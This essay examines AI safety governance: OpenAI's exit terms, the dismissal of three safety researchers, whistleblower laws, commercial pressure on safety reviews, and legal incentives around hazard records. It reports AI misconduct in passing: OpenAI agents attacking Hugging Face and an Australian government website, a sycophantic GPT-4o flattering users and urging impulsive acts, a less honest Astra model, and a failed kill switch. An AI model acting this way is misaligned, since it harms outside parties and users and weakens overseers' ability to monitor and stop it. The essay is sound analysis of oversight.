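Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecast AI progress, refused to sign when he resigned that April. He valued his equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, a reprint of a New York Times article. In 2023 he had told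 Sam Altman, the chief executive, that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree but little changed.

The news site Vox revealed the exit terms in May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman said he was embarrassed not to have known about the terms, and the company promised to drop the clause and release former employees from it. But a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out, and nobody can count the warnings that former employees withheld.

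In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Some current OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously because, Kokotajlo said, they feared retaliation. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They also wrote that whistleblower laws were little help, because the laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

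The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements to silence staff, to support open criticism, and to let employees report safety concerns anonymously. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said the company already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". That didn't fully answer the letter, since OpenAI would still decide what to do about a report to its hotline. Staff also had reason to doubt that OpenAI would always offer confidentiality. After the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023, an outside investigation gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

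### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times viewed the messages and reported this on September 29, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

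Some parts of the story have better support than others. The reporters saw the employees' emails, as well as messages in which staff asked about weaknesses in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The article, which DT Next reprinted, also reports that executives told the two employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. It does not make clear whether the reporters read that answer or heard about it. The claims that OpenAI then added no security measures, and that it dismissed similar concerns for months or acted on them too slowly, come from the workers, who spoke anonymously.

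OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. The article quotes no denial that the emails exist. It discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The two employees were right to worry about monitoring, since OpenAI later estimated that its improved monitoring would have raised an alert before the break-in. But the public has only a newspaper's description of the emails, so outsiders can't tell how specific the warning was or whether it concerned the tests that went wrong. OpenAI's executives presumably receive many warnings, and reporters are much more likely to hear about one that came true.

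Even so, the executives' reported answer was poor because it addressed the schedule instead of the risk they were asked about. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the employees could have filed a differing professional opinion, and someone would have had to explain in writing why the existing monitoring was good enough. The explanation might have been wrong, but the employees could have challenged it.

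The warnings also seem to have stayed inside the company after the attack. OpenAI did not mention them when it answered questions from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, on August 31, according to a later letter from Casar and 19 colleagues (described in Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

Outsiders who reported security flaws also had mixed experiences. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's security chief wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed users' chat logs. He said that his report languished in the official reporting programme until he contacted the security chief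 and friends at the company, who all responded. A junior employee without such friends would have had to rely on the official programme.

### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and had argued that METR needed more access. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Some new designs would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would leave monitors less to check.

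The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On September 1, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI's security team then asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected them of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, who was chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and also helped METR with its investigation. Some of the researchers had set their chats with him on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

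OpenAI has given few details, so most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from the people it dismissed.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals |
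| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared | As above |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself |

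The three researchers call these reasons pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave no details of what he had said or when, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the company fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They also wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator.

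Both sides accept that the researchers raised safety concerns inside OpenAI, that the company investigated the researchers before dismissing them, and that staff used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI also says it strongly agrees with the researchers' recommendations to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor models. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers mishandled sensitive information and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals.

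Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from what is public. The company has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, and it may be withholding evidence to protect the people involved. Authorities had recently arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. But OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and Wang's case is especially hard to understand if her access to the inbox was not the problem.

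Both accounts could also be partly true. A company may ignore violations of a rule for years and then enforce it against someone who has become a nuisance. It would help to know whether OpenAI's investigators found other employees who used Signal with outsiders and, if so, what happened to them. Korbak said that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

Similar disputes had occurred before. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. In each case the company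 gave a reason unrelated to safety that outsiders could not check.

#### Are colleagues now afraid to speak?

Korbak said former colleagues were telling him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance. But it's plausible whether or not OpenAI retaliated, because employees can't see the evidence about that either. They only know that three colleagues who criticised the company and talked to outsiders lost their jobs in one afternoon. In Edmondson's hospital study, too, nurses' willingness to report errors appeared to depend on what they expected to happen to them if they did.

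Unclear rules make this worse. The three researchers wrote that OpenAI was inventing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that staff no longer knew what they could say to outside experts. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for talking to auditors. Anthropic came closer to this in its October arrangement with METR, when it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research also has clear rules, but they limit Apollo to an approved list of staff.

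Politicians have taken up the researchers' case. On October 29, Casar and his colleagues asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked him to explain by November 13 what the three researchers had shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, filed that month, also alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety.

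### What does the law protect?

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, unless a law forbids it. The main federal whistleblower law covers only government employees, and most protections for private-sector employees apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack as an example. It's unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told the government, because an inadequately monitored test is not necessarily illegal.

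A California law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers. The European Union protects a wider group of people, as would a bill before the US Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Not yet passed |
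| Who is covered? | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What can they report? | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and a failure to respond to a specific danger to the public |
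| Whom can they tell? | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over them or the problem | Their employer or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Congress, the Justice Department or their employer |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee each month on the investigation. It must also regularly share the reports with its directors and officers, so the directors should see a report even if a manager ignores it.

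SB 53's protections have two limits. They cover safety specialists, so an engineer or a contractor who comes across a problem may not qualify. Sayidali and colleagues also point out that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. If an employee had predicted what happened to Hugging Face, where the agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of data, the risk they described might not have met that threshold. They could have argued that the same weakness might lead to something far worse, or that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework, which the law requires large developers to follow. But an employee who has to work out a legal argument before raising a concern may decide not to raise it.

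In the EU, an employer that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and respond within three months. If the employer later dismisses the person who made the report, it must prove that the report was not the reason. This burden of proof greatly helps someone in the position of the three researchers, who cannot see the company's evidence, but the EU rules probably do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

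Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect someone who reasonably believes that a developer has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger is far from catastrophic. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also prevent companies from using employment contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration.

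Grassley has tried several ways to pass these protections. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed adding nearly identical ones to the annual defence bill. In late September he sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The whistleblower bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state laws on frontier AI safety with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Employees in California could lose protection if Congress replaced SB 53 without providing equivalent safeguards.

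Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would settle the dispute over the three researchers. Both protect reports to the government or the employer, but OpenAI's complaint is about how the researchers handled information, including their contact with people at outside safety organisations. The researchers might have a case if they could show that OpenAI really dismissed them for raising concerns internally. An employer's motive is hard to prove under any of these laws, though the EU's rules put the burden of proof on the employer.

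### Do staff trust the channels?

OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and a published policy on raising concerns, but outsiders can infer little from these about whether staff use them. Boeing also had a reporting channel, and it was only through interviews that an outside panel learned employees doubted its confidentiality. Nobody has published a comparable study of a frontier AI developer, so the evidence is mostly anecdotes from people who were unhappy enough to talk to reporters. Staff whose concerns were handled well have no reason to contact the press, so their experiences are likely to be missing.

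A useful survey would ask employees whether they know where to take a concern, whether they have ever kept one to themselves, and, if they reported one, whether they heard back. An outside body would need to run it, since an employee who distrusts their company's hotline is unlikely to say so in a survey the company runs. The results should show each team separately.

### What aviation offers that AI developers lack

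Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, a neutral party, instead of the regulator, and get limited immunity in return. NASA sends each pilot proof of filing and publishes what it learns in a monthly bulletin, so pilots can see that somebody reads the reports.

Staff at AI developers have no neutral recipient of this kind for their reports. They can tell their employer, which may want to keep the problem quiet, or California's attorney general, whose office is suing OpenAI. Reporting to an enforcer is appropriate when an employer is ignoring a serious danger. But a researcher who misconfigured a test and wants to warn colleagues at other companies is more like the airline crew that narrowly missed a mountain in 1974. That researcher needs a place to describe the mistake without starting an investigation. Embedded assessors could fill part of this role, but only if staff could approach them in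 confidence.

Limited immunity for employees who report their own mistakes would be just as useful. Wang says she immediately reported her mistake with the executive's email and lost her job over it. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. A written rule would let employees rely on that promise when deciding whether to report a mistake. The developer would have to write the rule itself, since even in aviation, immunity does not bind a pilot's employer.

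Anonymity would be harder to guarantee at AI developers than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft into the same airports, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. Perhaps five people at an AI developer know about a particular flaw in a training run, and their manager could guess who wrote the report. A neutral body could delay publication or combine reports from several companies to make the reporter harder to identify, but there are only a few frontier developers.

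### Equity, secrecy and rival employers

Much of an AI researcher's pay may be equity. OpenAI no longer threatens to take back former employees' vested equity, but someone it dismisses can still lose equity that has not vested. Even if nobody retaliates, an employee with a large stake also stands to lose money if a public warning lowers the company's value. Nurses and first officers rarely have so much of their wealth invested in the employer they would be criticising.

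Secrecy also makes some concerns hard to report to outsiders. A pilot who reports descending too early reveals nothing a rival airline could use. Balesni's concern was about the design of new models, which is among an AI developer's most valuable secrets, so he could hardly explain the danger to an outsider without coming close to revealing the design. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has the same difficulty because it excludes model designs. Developers could let a few assessors examine designs on company premises under strict confidentiality, and publish only whether people can still monitor the model.

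AI researchers do have one advantage in that they can easily find another job. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that developers respond to objections partly because they fear losing staff or struggling to hire. Staff can also exert pressure together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, and he returned within days. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea in September, although by then an Anthropic researcher had also resigned with a widely shared public warning.

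An employee who objects alone has less power, and safety can suffer when concerned staff can easily leave. By May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had left OpenAI, including both leaders of the team responsible for controlling future, more powerful models. One of the two, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". His resignation drew attention to the problem, but OpenAI then closed the team and lost people who might have objected to later decisions.

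## Can an internal safety review withstand commercial pressure?

A company can believe its safety reviewers and still release the model, because delay costs the company money while an accident would mostly hurt other people.

### Who gains from a delay?

In an invented example, a developer could hold back a release for a month while staff fix a weakness. The delay would cost it $50 million in lost profit. It would also cut the chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm by two percentage points, say from 3% to 1%. The avoided harm is worth, on average,

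0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million

Society therefore gains four times what the delay costs. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through compensation, fines and lost business, it would gain $20 million by waiting and have a net loss of $30 million. It would wait only if it expected to bear more than a quarter of the harm. Three changes could alter its decision.

| Situation | Developer's gain from waiting | Developer's cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
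|---|---|---|---|
| It bears a tenth of the harm | $20 million | $50 million | Release |
| Courts make it bear three-tenths | $60 million | $50 million | Wait |
| A shared rule makes its rival wait too, so it keeps $40 million of business | $20 million | $10 million | Wait |
| Customers worth $40 million will buy only after a thorough review | $60 million | $50 million | Wait |

Liability stops working once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A developer with $2 billion in assets can pay for at most a fifth of the harm from a $10 billion accident, whatever a court orders. A shared rule helps only if it covers the rival that would otherwise take the developer's customers, and customers have to be able to tell a thorough review from a careless one.

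The two-percentage-point reduction in risk is also an estimate. If executives think the delay would cut the risk by only half a point, even a developer that paid for all the harm would save just $50 million in expected damages, which is what the delay would cost. People who want to launch have a reason to prefer the lower estimate, and reviewers can seldom prove that the higher one is right.

### The update that users liked

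On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained how the update had passed its review. Engineers had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for the kinds of answers that ChatGPT users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

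Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and personality. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's responses to two versions of a product.

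OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally gave good results, and users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while and its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to launch.

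By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. The A/B results were also less independent of the model's training than they looked, because the model had learned partly from thumbs-up ratings and OpenAI uses the same ratings to judge A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore tend to do well in them. The two trips on the imaginary reactor had a similar weakness when they shared a circuit.

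OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and changed its approval rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its reviews and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline or a rival, so it is not direct evidence that commercial pressure overrode a review. But users' approval is a commercial measure as well as a sign of quality, and the company let it outweigh the testers' doubts. OpenAI also doesn't reveal how many testers had doubts or whether any asked for a delay. The mistake was easy to reverse because a company can restore an old chatbot in a day, whereas it could not undo a break-in.

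### Less time and fewer people

Reviewers can lose influence without anyone overruling them if they have too little time to find problems. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, down from several months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. People familiar with the tests blamed competition for the shorter schedule. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

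Automation can speed up a fixed set of tests, but it helps less in finding problems nobody thought to test for, as the sycophancy release showed a few weeks later. More frequent testing isn't always better either. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

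In May 2025 NPR reported that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to have software handle up to 90% of the reviews that check planned changes to products such as Instagram for risks to privacy or to children. Human reviewers had previously had to approve these changes. Under the plan, a product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and receive an instant decision. Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions, that it was automating only low-risk ones, and that people would still examine new and complex issues. However, the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety.

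The plan's safety depends on who decides that a change is low-risk. If the software relies on the questionnaire, it is trusting a description written by the team that wants to launch. Human reviewers don't guarantee safety either. Several of Meta's departments approved the chatbot rules that allowed romantic conversations with children.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

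Anthropic's safety framework had a similar clause, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer were about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

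There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one developer's delay might cut the chance of an accident by only half a percentage point instead of two. Society would then gain only $50 million from the delay. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and the company that wants to release its model also decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

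#### Anthropic's changed pledge

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company removed that pledge from version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

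Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Some of the safeguards it might need later could be impossible without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

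Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to release would be greatest. Anthropic has since added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July).

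Anthropic replaced the pledge with a published list of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the old rule discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. They preferred honesty to a promise the company would not keep. But they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic would still mostly be judging itself.

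Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. But even a promise that a company can withdraw may help its reviewers. Anthropic credits the old policy with making it develop better classifiers to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Under that policy, a reviewer could tell colleagues that the model needed the classifiers before launch, whereas it is harder to insist on a goal that the company has described as nonbinding.

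### A board that could not use its power

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it learned of Altman's dismissal only just before the public did. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Investors pressed for his return. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and many had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

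A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate the dismissal concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused its decision. The dispute was not over a safety review of a particular model, and the directors gave staff very little explanation. A board with specific evidence that a model was dangerous might have kept more support.

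Even so, the directors discovered that their power depended on OpenAI's researchers, who could have taken their work to Microsoft. A shipyard manager who dislikes a SUBSAFE decision can't take the submarine elsewhere. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had an interest in defending their actions, but few people have had such direct experience of the problem.

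### Did reviewers cause the stops of 2026?

OpenAI gave up research time and a product launch in 2026. In August it put a major training run on hold because of the risk that its models could be used for hacking. In September it halted training of its most capable models for 11 days and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026). These decisions might seem to support him.

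But they all came after the public had learned of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI came under even more pressure in late September. On September 23 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics website in June, and days later OpenAI disclosed incidents involving American federal agencies. The company had a Safety Advisory Group before the attack, yet in June on-call staff advised against stopping a test run, and executives reportedly responded to a warning about monitoring by citing the schedule.

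The attack may have changed OpenAI's decisions by changing what an accident would cost it. In the invented example, if a public scandal raises the developer's share of the harm from a tenth to three-tenths, a delay that would have lost it $30 million gains it $10 million instead. The developer could therefore make opposite decisions before and after the scandal, even if its reviewers presented the same evidence both times.

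Internal review still mattered. OpenAI's staff learned from internal tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, which public alarm could not have revealed. Since the sycophancy release, deception had also been grounds for blocking a launch, although OpenAI has not said whether that rule decided the matter. Most plausibly, the incidents made executives willing to stop a model, and the reviewers gave them evidence about which one.

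Better evidence for internal review would be a company halting a model's development or release at great expense, without outside complaints. The closest example is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to activate stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as a precaution, before it had established that its model had crossed the threshold for them. But Anthropic says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so the decision was only a mild test of whether internal review can withstand commercial pressure. Companies may also have made more expensive decisions that they never announced, since they have little reason to publicize a dangerous model they abandoned.

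Even if executives decide to stop a model, the equipment for stopping it can fail. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed on September 20, and the model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it manually.

### A standards body for the whole industry

Even without another accident, shared rules could reduce the commercial disadvantage of waiting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, according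 to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working to set up an AI safety organization, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the news site Wallstreetcn, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how developers should meet their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself.

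Their model is FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body with US government backing, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The White House considered a public-private regulator, but 李 reports that the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

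A shared standard would give a head of safety a stronger case for delaying a release, because the company's rivals would have to meet it too. However, the companies did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download. If the customers would go to Meta, waiting would still cost $50 million under a rule that binds only the other three companies.

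Competitors who agree to delay their products may also break competition law, so Amodei asked for a narrow exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, because the rules could protect them from newcomers. His concern is legitimate, since three companies that write the definition of a safe model could write one that only they can afford to meet. Letting smaller developers and independent experts help write the standards would reduce that danger but would also slow agreement.

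A government can bind companies that would rather not join. On November 10, 2026, Australia announced plans to require every frontier AI company operating there to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, or face significant penalties. The government announced the recommendations of its review into the OpenAI agent that had entered the health website on the same day. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that the government has not yet published draft legislation or decided which models the rules would cover.

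## Does the law help or hinder honest hazard records?

An engineer who writes "agents could reach the internet during this test" gives colleagues a chance to fix the problem. If nobody fixes it and the agents attack another company, that company's lawyers can use the sentence as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. The developer therefore has a reason to want the hazard fixed but not written down, although HAZOP, FMEA and STPA all depend on a written record.

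A court can find a company negligent for a danger it didn't know about but should have foreseen. A company's knowledge matters more for punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the worst conduct. California allows them when, for example, a company consciously disregarded other people's safety. A record of a serious hazard that nobody tried to fix is strong evidence of such disregard.

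Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would cost a developer $50 million in compensation. A written record of the hazard would add $150 million in punitive damages. With no record, the developer's expected cost is $5 million. If writing the hazard down leads staff to cut the chance to 2%, the expected cost falls to $4 million:

0.02 × $200 million = $4 million

But if they cut it only to 4%, the expected cost rises to $8 million. The developer would save money by staying ignorant, even though the record had made an accident less than half as likely. These invented figures assume that a record always leads to punitive damages, which is too pessimistic, because a record of prompt and careful work can be a company's best defence.

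### What can a company keep out of court?

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which a party must hand over relevant internal documents. In the United States these can include emails, chat messages and HAZOP worksheets. Legal privilege keeps certain communications out of discovery, mainly confidential exchanges in which a client seeks legal advice.

Attorney-client privilege protects less than many employees suppose. In Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981), the US Supreme Court held that it covers what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that a test environment has a flaw, the lawyer's note may be privileged, but opposing lawyers can still question the engineer about the flaw under oath. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary engineering email doesn't make it privileged. Privilege also doesn't cover advice that a client uses to commit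 a crime or fraud. A company generally gives up privilege by showing a privileged communication to an outsider, so developers have a reason to withhold some documents from embedded assessors.

A separate rule protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A hazard analysis done as a normal part of design would not qualify, and even an investigation after an accident may not. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had a security company investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit.

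### General Motors' list of words

General Motors (GM) sold small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags could stop working. GM took 11 years to act. Insurance Journal (2014) reported in June of that year that the switch was linked to at least 13 deaths, and GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

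GM asked Anton Valukas, the chairman of a law firm that already worked for it, to find out why its ignition switch recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*.

One of the documents was a 2008 presentation that taught employees how to write about safety. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* lists some of the replacement wording the presentation suggested.

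| Instead of | Employees should write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |

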